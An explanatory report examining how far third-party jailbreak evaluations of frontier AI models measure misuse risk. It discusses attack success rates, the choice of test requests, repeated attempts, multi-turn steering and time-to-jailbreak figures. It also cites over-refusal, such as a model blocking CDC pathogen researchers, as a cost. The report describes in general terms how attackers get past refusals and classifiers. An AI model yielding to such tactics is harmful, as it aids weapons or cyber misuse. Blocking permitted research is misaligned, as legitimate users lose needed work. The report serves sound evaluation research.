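# How Reliable Are Third-Party Jailbreak Evaluations as Measures of Misuse Risk?

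## What a jailbreak evaluation is and what it is taken to show

A jailbreak evaluation tests whether people can get an AI model to help with something harmful that its developer wants it to refuse. The tester takes a set of harmful requests, tries to get past the model's defences, and counts how often that works. Developers run these tests on their own models. A test run by an outside party, such as a government institute, non-profit, security company or individual researcher, is a third-party evaluation, whether or not the developer cooperates.

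The tests matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because those could give the most help to someone planning a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. People read the results as evidence of misuse risk, meaning the likelihood and scale of harm from people deliberately using a model to do damage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, cites internal and external jailbreak testing as grounds for calling the model significantly more robust than its predecessors. Results can also count against a model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts how the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after outside companies reported a jailbreak.

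### The safeguards around a model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and developers combine several kinds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a full set for one model. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor the conversation or the model's internal activity and block what looks dangerous. OpenAI also searches for abuse after the fact and acts against the people behind it. Finally, it treats users differently. Accounts that it rates as risky get a model that refuses more, and a small group of testers gets the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

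An attacker can therefore fail at several points, and a tester usually encounters only some of them. For example, a tester who sends prompts for an afternoon cannot find out whether an ordinary customer would be banned after a month of suspicious questions.

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. People who run a copy on their own machines can leave out the safeguards outside the model and also remove its tendency to refuse. A prompting test therefore gives only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse such a model.

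### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Typically the attacker wraps a forbidden request in extra text, and the model answers it instead of refusing. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same extra text works across many different requests, even in unrelated fields. One early universal jailbreak, a role-play prompt, got ChatGPT to produce material ranging from cyberattack advice to sexual content. A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few.

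The difference matters because causing serious harm usually takes more than one question. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies contrasts getting a model to say something toxic once with having a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful, accurate information from it through a process that needs many exchanges. Someone with only a narrow jailbreak has to find another whenever they get stuck, and each search gives the developer's monitoring another chance to detect them.

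Testers have not agreed on how widely a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". The non-profit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), applies the word to an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single domain, such as chemistry or cyber. By that rule, a technique that works on 80% of cyber requests and nothing else is universal, but one that works on 70% of requests in every domain is not. Readers therefore need a tester's definition to interpret a claim that the tester "found a universal jailbreak".

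### A typical evaluation, in order

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good worked example because its procedure is short and complete.

The tester first chooses base requests, which are harmful requests with no jailbreak applied. CAISI used 30 requests about offensive cyber operations and gave each a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders need help with many of the same technical tasks.

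Testers then apply attacks to the requests. CAISI first sent the requests unaltered to see which ones the model would refuse. For each model, it then used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Other testers build their own attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 attacks from known techniques. They picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker picked the other 500.

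To collect the answers, the tester has to decide which version of the system to attack and which safeguards to leave on. CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services, in the configuration the public gets, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers. It warns that Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

Next, a person, a fixed rule or another AI model judges which answers count as successful attacks. CAISI used AI graders to mark whether each answer fully complied. It separately measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a model can comply with a jailbreak and still produce nothing useful.

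In the last step, most testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of base requests for which they count the attack as successful. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate is a fraction of the attacker's goals, not of the attacks. A tester who takes one answer per request reports a one-shot rate. One who takes K answers and counts the request as a success if any of them succeeds reports a best-of-K rate, which is normally higher for the same model. Some testers use other measures. Davies reports the time his team needed to break a model, which he calls a rough metric, and FAR.AI estimates a cost in dollars.

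### Who does the testing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts outside assessments into three groups: those that check the developer's own tests, those that examine the model by independent methods, and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. Attacks on safeguards belong to the second group, but the people who carry them out have quite different positions and motives.

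The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works closely with developers. For one round of tests on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguard systems and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain protections so that the institute could probe the others one at a time. The institute does this work to give governments an understanding of AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. These purposes call for somewhat different evidence, because a developer can repair a flaw from one good example, but a government that wants to know how large a risk is needs something closer to a measurement.

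CAISI is the institute's American counterpart. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's official page now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The assessments it published up to the summer use the old name, which is still more familiar.

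FAR.AI, based in Berkeley, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which anyone may try to break models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on one of these contests, which sought attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, contributes biology expertise that most security testers lack. Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, has published jailbreak tests of models including DeepSeek's R1.

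Developers also pay outside researchers, or bounty hunters, for each flaw they report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that people who find a jailbreak outside a bounty programme have no safe and reliable way to tell the company. As a result, some findings presumably stay out of the public record.

### From a bypassed refusal to harm

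For a jailbreak to cause real damage, several things have to happen in turn. Someone has to try to misuse the model, the safeguard has to fail, and the model's answer has to be correct. The person then has to be able to use the answer, which may take skill, equipment or money that no chatbot supplies. Finally, the act has to succeed without the police or a company's security team stopping it first.

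A jailbreak score covers the second link well and the third in part. The tester supplies the first link by playing the attacker, so the score doesn't measure how many real people would try, or how hard. Timm and colleagues state explicitly that they are measuring "safeguard robustness".

On the third link, testers commonly check that an answer is detailed but not that it is correct. CAISI says its biology test assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy". When Timm and colleagues had people label answers to check their automated judges, an answer to a highly technical request had to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, but no expert had to assess it. Leaving out that step is reasonable because such experts are scarce and expensive, but it means that a fluent, incorrect recipe can count as a success.

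The test does not measure the fourth and fifth links. Researchers study the fourth as "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. An answer that repeats a textbook may be a complete failure of the safeguard but give hardly any uplift.

The links also affect one another. The people best able to defeat a safeguard may be those who need the model's help least. A jailbreak can also degrade the answer it elicits; CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. One model's score is not enough to determine how likely the safeguard link is to fail for a given attacker, because an attacker can switch to another model if the first one refuses. For this reason, FAR.AI argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models attackers can access.

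A jailbreak evaluation's score can overstate the danger if the model's answers are wrong or useless, and understate it if real attackers are more patient than the tester was.

### What the number estimates

Even if a tester wants to know only about the safeguard, it is not obvious what a figure such as 20% measures. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft study this question using tools from statistics and the social sciences.

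If 65% of patients in a medical trial survive for three years on a new treatment, against 40% on the old one, those rates describe the patients in the trial. Doctors care about the result because it helps them estimate the survival rate among all the patients who might receive the treatment, which statisticians call the estimand. An attack success rate likewise describes what happened in one test, and people use it to estimate how often attacks of some kind would succeed in general.

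"Of some kind" has to come from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. In the version that Chouldechova and colleagues propose, a threat model has three parts: a criterion *s* that settles which answers really count as harmful, a distribution *D* of the requests that attackers would make, and the conditions *C* under which they work, including their methods and resources. For an attacker who gets one answer per request, the estimand is then

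α = Pr[ s(R, P) = 1 ],

where P is a request drawn from *D* and R is the model's answer to it when someone attacks under conditions *C*. No tester can observe α directly. What they can compute is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ),

the average verdict of an actual judge J (1 for success, 0 for failure) over n actual requests. In CAISI's cyber test, 30 requests stand in for everything that malicious users might ask in that area, AI graders stand in for the true criterion, and the best of 30 public jailbreaks stands in for an attacker who collects known tricks and keeps whichever works.

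Comparing such rates is meaningful when two conditions hold. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are worth comparing. Comparing one tester's best-of-50 rate with another's one-shot rate is much like judging a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. The second condition is measurement validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. This requires requests that a safe model should refuse and a judge that agrees closely enough with *s*.

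Both depend on the choice of *s*. The researchers imagine a tester who defines a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise, and the tester could measure it accurately, but the result would show nothing about safety. Real studies use better definitions, but most equate safety with refusal, which is open to dispute. Because *s* depends only on the request and the answer, even a perfect measurement of α describes only the text and falls well short of measuring misuse risk.

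Validity differs from reliability, which is whether repeating a test gives the same result. Suppose a model complies with 6 of 30 requests. If the 30 are a random sample of what attackers ask, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 10% to 37%, so a second sample could easily give a noticeably different figure. More requests would narrow that range, but if the judge consistently mistakes confident nonsense for real help, the tester would still get a wrong figure, even if it was stable.

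Many jailbreak tests look for a working attack rather than measure how often attacks succeed. A single success shows that the flaw exists, without any need for statistical sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. It is strong evidence against any claim that a model cannot be broken, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed or how many people could have found this one. Failure to find an attack is weaker evidence that a model is safe. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models in its first ranking, but described the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because it had tried a representative set of attacks and had deliberately held some back. The Frontier Model Forum adds that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that the most dangerous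 methods may be discovered only after release, when many more people start trying.

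## Which harmful requests are tested

One harmful request is enough to show that a jailbreak can work, but measuring its success rate takes many, and the result depends heavily on which ones the tester picks. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests about biological weapons and 20% of requests to write insults. By changing the proportions of the two, a tester can get almost any success rate between 5% and 80% with the same model and attack.

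A jailbreak score generalises only to the population of requests that the test sample came from. But most testers wrote or borrowed requests until they had enough, rather than sampling them from a population.

### How testers assemble their requests

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a representative public benchmark, has 100 base requests, ten in each of ten categories. Its makers chose the categories with OpenAI's usage policies in mind. They wrote 55% of the requests and took the rest from other public lists, with 18% from AdvBench and 27% from the collection behind HarmBench. Nobody has evidence that attackers ask about the ten subjects equally often, so the even split is a convenience. Because some requests appear on more than one list, a model's poor results on all three are not fully independent.

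Chouldechova and colleagues describe one sensible population to sample, the harmful requests that people actually send to a deployed system. The success rate on a random sample of those requests would estimate how often the system helps with harm in ordinary use. Developers have the records needed to draw this sample, but outside testers generally don't. People do send such requests. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, a July 2026 news story in The Next Web, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade the previous summer. Experts who read some of the conversations thought the answers were dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

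Even a random sample of real requests would not suit every purpose. Many of those users may have just been curious, and the few people able to carry out an attack would make up a tiny share of the sample. A government worried about those few may reasonably prefer requests that specialists have written to match what such a person would need. The score then describes only the specialists' requests. It is still useful, as long as nobody reads it as the share of all dangerous requests that get through.

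### "Harmful" requests that a safe model should answer

Testers also have to make sure their requests are harmful. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 questions in 16 categories. They built the categories by merging the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They picked questions from earlier lists, threw out duplicates and irrelevant ones, had a language model generate more, and screened those by hand. Two annotators checked that each question violated the policy for its category.

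Even with no jailbreak, the attack success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, which is odd given how careful the procedure sounds. Either the models had almost no defences, or many of the questions were ones that a safe model should answer. The breakdown by category, averaged over the eight models, suggests the second explanation.

| Category | Success with no attack | Average success with a jailbreak |
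|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 64% |
| Impersonation | 88% | 61% |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 44% |
| Physical harm | 10% | 40% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 34% |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 38% |

The jailbreaks raise the success rate in the lower half of the table but reduce it in the upper half, probably because the models had little reason to refuse those requests in the first place, so the extra text could only confuse them or garble the question. The success rate falls in six of the 16 categories: the four in the upper half of the table, well-being infringement and unauthorised practice. These six account for more than three quarters of all successes without an attack. Excluding them lowers the average success rate without an attack from 41% to about 15%.

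Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions. Those under adult content include requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They also compared each of the ten political questions with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran the study. That policy forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They found one question that a model could not answer without clearly violating the policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly harmless. Most of the questions ask whether the model *can* do something, so a model that replies "yes, which issues matter to your campaign?" has produced nothing forbidden. Llama 3 replied to some of them in roughly that way, and it refused the one question that was a clear violation.

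Chu and colleagues wrote that although OpenAI explicitly prohibits political activities, attacks in that category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate of any category. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to make models follow policy. That conclusion doesn't follow if only one question in ten clearly breaks the policy. The high rate mostly shows that the models answered ordinary questions about campaigning.

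The re-reading is partly open to dispute. OpenAI's policy also forbade "facilitating" the listed activities, so a strict reader could count all seven borderline questions as violations, which would make eight of the ten questions fair tests. The annotators were also working from the merged policy, which is not any single company's policy. But conclusions about OpenAI's policy require questions that violate it, and how many of these ten do depends on how the reader judges the seven borderline ones.

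Other results in the study are more reliable. In the categories where the models refused nearly everything without a jailbreak, a rise to between 34% and 47% is evidence that jailbreaks work, although some of the rise may come from the extra tries several attacks got. Ranking the categories is riskier because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such a ranking to giving a novice's test in adult content and a graduate-level one in hate speech.

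### Fifty successes out of fifty

In January 2025, Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 model. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 harmful behaviours in HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each. All 50 attacks succeeded, and the assessment cost less than $50.

Unlike most testers, Cisco did sample from a defined population, so ordinary statistics apply. If the true success rate on such requests is *p*, the chance of 50 successes in a row is *p*⁵⁰. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

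*p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93.

Cisco's result would be very surprising if the true rate were much below 93%, that is, if R1 resisted more than about 26 of the 400 behaviours on the list.

This is a strong result about HarmBench as a whole, but HarmBench covers very different kinds of harm. SecurityWeek lists seven categories, which include copyright violations, harassment and misinformation as well as cybercrime and chemical weapons. The evidence for any one category is much weaker. If eight of the 50 requests concerned chemical weapons, eight successes out of eight would give a lower bound of only 63% on the success rate for that category. Cisco also writes that its 50 requests covered six categories, so the sample may have included no requests from one of the seven.

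The comparisons with other models need similar care. In the same test, Meta's Llama 3.1 had a success rate of 96%, according to Futurism, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Out of 50 requests, those are 48, 13 and 18 successes. The difference between DeepSeek R1 and Llama was two requests, which could easily be luck. The 95% intervals for o1 (16% to 40%) and Claude (24% to 50%) also overlap too much to rank those two models. The gap between R1 and o1, however, is far too large to be chance.

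A narrower set of requests is more useful for judging catastrophic misuse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak developed for the model's predecessor still worked without changes. These rates are almost the same as Cisco's, but they don't include copyright questions.

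### Near-duplicate requests

The calculation for R1 assumes that every request provides new information, but request lists are often repetitive. For example, Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench. A model that answers one of these will probably answer most of the others, so the 24 give a tester far less information than 24 unrelated requests would.

Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

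n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of requests, m is the number in each group of similar requests, and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly the results within a group agree. The similarity makes no difference if ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single request if ρ is 1. For example, if 50 requests fall into ten groups of five and ρ is 0.8 (invented but plausible numbers), the effective sample size is 50/4.2, or about 12. A result of 12 successes out of 12 gives a lower bound of about 74%, compared with 93% for 50 out of 50.

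Cisco's bound holds for HarmBench however repetitive its requests are, because a random sample reflects whatever repetition is in the list. The correction matters when someone generalizes from HarmBench to harmful requests at large, as most readers of a headline will.

### The 88% figure for biological weapons

A July 2026 headline in The Next Web mentioned both "bioweapon queries" and attack success rates of up to 88%. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the story reports that Cisco researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. It adds that the team tested 15 models from five companies, with success rates from 8% to 88%. A reader would naturally conclude that at least one model helped with biological weapons 88% of the time.

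The figure almost certainly comes from a different test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report from May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from the same five companies and found success rates from 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could hold a conversation with the model. Their requests cover many kinds of harm, and their discussion of the results includes rates for murder (61%), forest exploitation (51%), branded content (48%) and bomb threats (4%), among others, but none for biological weapons. The 88% rate was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and Grok is not one of the three chatbots in the five-turn demonstration. The rates were between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models, between 12% and 25% for OpenAI's, and 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

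The Next Web's account of the biology demonstration does not report how many requests the researchers tried, how dangerous those requests were, how often the attempts failed or who checked the answers. "Information about biological weapons" could mean the history of a state programme or something a person could use. The demonstration shows that a persistent user can get three leading chatbots to discuss things they are supposed to avoid, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

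Conley and Chang have far more data for their general test, with 6,986 attacks, or about 466 per model. If the attacks were independent, the 88% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. But they come from 1,456 conversations, nearly five attacks per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. If each conversation counted only once, the average model would have about 97 conversations and the margin would be about six points.

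The choice of prompts is a bigger problem than the margin. Cisco's team chose them partly for breadth and partly for their high success rates, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but raises the measured rate. Conley and Chang acknowledge this and write that their category results should be read as properties of a curated design, "not as an estimate of real-world prevalence". They also warn that they usually had only five attacks per model in each category, so those rates could only be multiples of 20%. A biology figure for a single model would therefore have been very rough. Pooled rates ran from 4% for bomb threats to 61% for murder, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of categories. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that a model's robustness differs between areas of harm.

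### Public and private request sets

Chouldechova and colleagues could find the problem with the political questions only because Chu and colleagues had published them. But developers can also train a model on published requests, either on purpose or because the text appears in web pages they collect. The model may then refuse those 160 questions but still answer similar ones. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a tester who runs the same benchmark on two versions of a system without knowing that the developer trained the newer version on the benchmark. The comparison is invalid even though the tester follows the same procedure both times.

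Private requests avoid this, at least for a while, but outsiders have to trust the tester that the requests are harmful, varied and about as hard as claimed. If the political questions had been private, people might still accept the finding about OpenAI's policy. Private sets also leak with use, because sending a request to a company's own service shows it to the company.

*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, mixes the two approaches. Experts wrote its 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public, according to Scale Labs. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial schemes. Scale AI also scores models on private prompts, in case the public ones have ended up in training data. Outsiders can read the public half and assume the rest is of similar quality, if the experts wrote it in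 the same way.

If a model refuses the public prompts much more often than the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public ones. With about 500 prompts in each set, a difference of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Another reason for secrecy in the most dangerous subjects is that a precise list of what a weapon-maker needs to ask could itself help one. FORTRESS uses only unclassified information, and public sets probably leave out the worst requests. A tester who keeps a set private could let a few outside specialists read it in confidence, or publish a random tenth of it. Either would have been enough to catch a problem as large as the one in the political category.

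### Why harmless requests belong in the test

If a tester sends only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the article that launched the benchmarking company's Safety Index on 1 December, gives this as the reason for testing harmless requests too. The index combines four public evaluations, including a version of FORTRESS, with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. It uses harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

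The type of mean used to combine scores can change which model ranks higher. Suppose refusing harmful requests gets two thirds of the weight and answering harmless ones gets one third. With an ordinary weighted average, a model that refuses everything scores 67 out of 100, while a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones scores 65. With a weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 64.

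Over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, interferes with legitimate work. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. A model that refuses everything helps no attacker on the day of the test, but developers have good reasons to loosen a safeguard that blocks scientists and paying customers. A low attack success rate that depends on blanket refusal may therefore not last past the next update. Testers also need harmless requests to interpret a drop in attack success rate from one model to the next. The new model may be better at recognising harm or may just refuse more of everything, and a tester who sent only harmful requests can't tell which.

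Writing harmless requests can also help researchers find mistakes in the harmful ones. Chu and colleagues' questions gave a model credit for declining to give tips about dating apps. If the researchers had needed to write a permitted political question to go with each forbidden one, they would have had to decide what distinguished the two, and would probably have noticed that several of their forbidden questions should have been permitted. An older public set, *XSTest*, uses this kind of pairing. Stanford AIMS Lab's page for it describes 450 prompts, in which harmless questions that sound dangerous appear beside similar unsafe ones. The lab now marks the set as saturated, which generally means that models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them.

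Artificial Analysis avoids borderline cases differently, by restricting its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. Industry partners helped choose the harms, and the company plans to add subtler ones later. The restriction should make the labels much more reliable than Chu and colleagues' were, but it also excludes much of what a competent attacker would ask. For example, the same biology can be used to develop vaccines or build weapons, and a patient attacker would phrase the question as a vaccine developer would. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model refuses flagrant requests, but much weaker evidence about how it handles requests carefully worded to look innocent.

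## How many attempts and how much effort the score allows

Two testers can send the same requests to the same model and report very different success rates because one sends each request once and the other sends it fifty times. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later try. Real attackers can also retry. To interpret a success rate, a reader therefore needs to know how many times the tester tried each request and how much skill went into the attempts.

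### From one try to many

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request with probability *p* each time someone sends it. Each try then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^K.

The one-shot rate for this request is *p*, and the formula gives the best-of-K rate, which can be much larger.

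| Chance per try | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the developer closes after the tenth attempt will do worse.

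### 89% against 31%

The last column of the table comes from a real case. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues, which introduced a jailbreak that varies the settings controlling how randomly a model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang's team reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, an established automated method, and concluded that their method was more effective.

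The researchers ran their own method under 49 settings and collected eight answers under each, so it had 392 chances to succeed on every request. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request and produced a candidate attack at every step, but the researchers took only one answer, from the final candidate. Their method's 89% is therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 31% is a one-shot rate.

How much more answers would have helped GCG depends on how its chance of success varied between requests, which can't be worked out from the 31% alone. If every request had a 31% chance of success, six answers per request would have raised the rate to 89%. If the attack always worked on 31% of the requests and never on the others, extra answers would have made no difference. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of GCG's 500 candidates, which would at least give both methods the same number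 of chances. Huang's team may still have the better method, but these two figures are not evidence for it.

Someone also has to find the good answer among the 392. Huang's team used an AI scorer to pick the most promising answer and showed the judge only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate only modestly compared with showing the judge every answer. A real attacker can easily tell an answer from a refusal but may be unable to tell a correct technical answer from 20 incorrect ones, so a best-of-K rate can overstate how often an attacker without expertise would succeed.

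### Asking again as a baseline

Chu and colleagues similarly gave each of the 17 jailbreak methods they compared about 50 tries per request, but gave the "no attack" baseline only one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%.

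The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap does not precisely measure how much the best jailbreak adds, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most answers. They also read the 160 requests and found many of them fairly harmless, and a model is likely to answer a harmless question eventually. Still, the result undermines the usual comparison between a jailbreak with many tries and a plain request with one. A tester who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new attack should also report the best-of-50 rate for repeating the plain request.

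Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful. Over 50 tries, if the errors are independent, it would record a success on about 39% of requests even if the model never helped. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its own jailbreak test. It expects results to vary more when the simulated attacker has a large budget, because both the model and the grader then have to be robust in every scenario.

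It isn't clear how far the 83% carries over to current systems. Llama 2 is an old model, and the researchers tested it without a separate classifier. A classifier that blocks a request once will probably block the same request on the fiftieth try, so repeating it gains the attacker very little.

### What an average of 1.4% can hide

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests on frontier models. It covers 54 models for chemical and biological weapons and gives each model's "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

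At first sight, 1.4% looks very safe. But if every request has a 1.4% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries each one 50 times will succeed on

1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 51%

of them. If instead 1.4% of the requests always get through and the rest never do, the rate after 50 tries is still 1.4%. There are many possibilities in between. For example, if 14% of requests have a 10% chance each and the rest have none, the one-try average is again 1.4%, and the rate after 50 tries is about 14%.

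If the tries are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's average shows only that its best-of-50 rate is between 1.4% and 51%. The rate is highest when every request has the same chance of success and lowest when the successes are concentrated in a handful of requests, because raising a request's chance from 0 to 1% adds far more to its best-of-50 rate than raising it from 50% to 51%.

Suppose someone needs answers to 20 different questions. If the chance of success is spread evenly across questions, they need about 71 tries per question on average, or roughly 1,400 in all, which is tedious but possible if their account isn't banned first. If the chance is concentrated in a few questions, almost all of theirs will be ones the model never answers.

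A tester could tell these cases apart just by sending every request twice. Both tries would succeed on only about 0.02% of requests if the successes were evenly spread, but on 1.4% if they were concentrated. Publishing the success rate for several values of K would also distinguish the two cases.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under each of Huang's 49 settings, collecting 49 answers per request under each setting. The average one-shot success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it gave a small chance to many others that had almost none before. A small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

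Average success rates also hide differences between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. That rate doesn't describe a typical contestant, because 74% of contestants never broke a model, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of succeeding, a contestant who sent just 100 would have had only a 6% chance of never breaking a model. Many of the unsuccessful contestants probably gave up early, and the successful ones presumably reused whatever worked.

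The contest also shows that "attempt" needs a definition. Gray Swan counts each message in the contest as an attempt, but its weapons tests include attacks that take several turns of conversation. An attacker who can reply to a refusal has more chances than one who gets a single message, even if each is counted as making one attempt. Conley and Chang recommend publishing the single-message and conversation rates side by side, and having a person review any model for which the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

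### Hours to a jailbreak

A tester can keep attacking a model until an attack works and report how long it took, instead of fixing the number of tries and counting the successes. This is useful when every model breaks eventually. The UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tested, so recording only whether each model broke would have given them all the same score.

In a talk in December 2025, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The older one took his team about 10 minutes to jailbreak, using a public attack they already knew. The newer one took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Times also differed for a single model, from about five hours for biological misuse to about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

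Each of these times appears to come from a single search, and search times vary a lot by luck. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady rate, two searches of equally robust models would differ by a factor of 10 or more about 18% of the time, and by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. By this rough estimate, the tenfold gap between 30 minutes and five hours could easily be luck, but the 42-fold gap between 10 minutes and seven hours probably isn't. More directly, the larger gap is believable because a known attack broke the older model, while breaking the newer one took hours of work.

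Davies attributes the improvement to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers, and much less to models becoming more intelligent. According to the summary of Davies' talk, data from a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan showed that a benchmark of general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This fits the difference between biology and other harms, because developers have worked hardest on the dangers that worry them most. It also means a long search for a jailbreak in biology is weak evidence of how well a model would resist attacks in another area.

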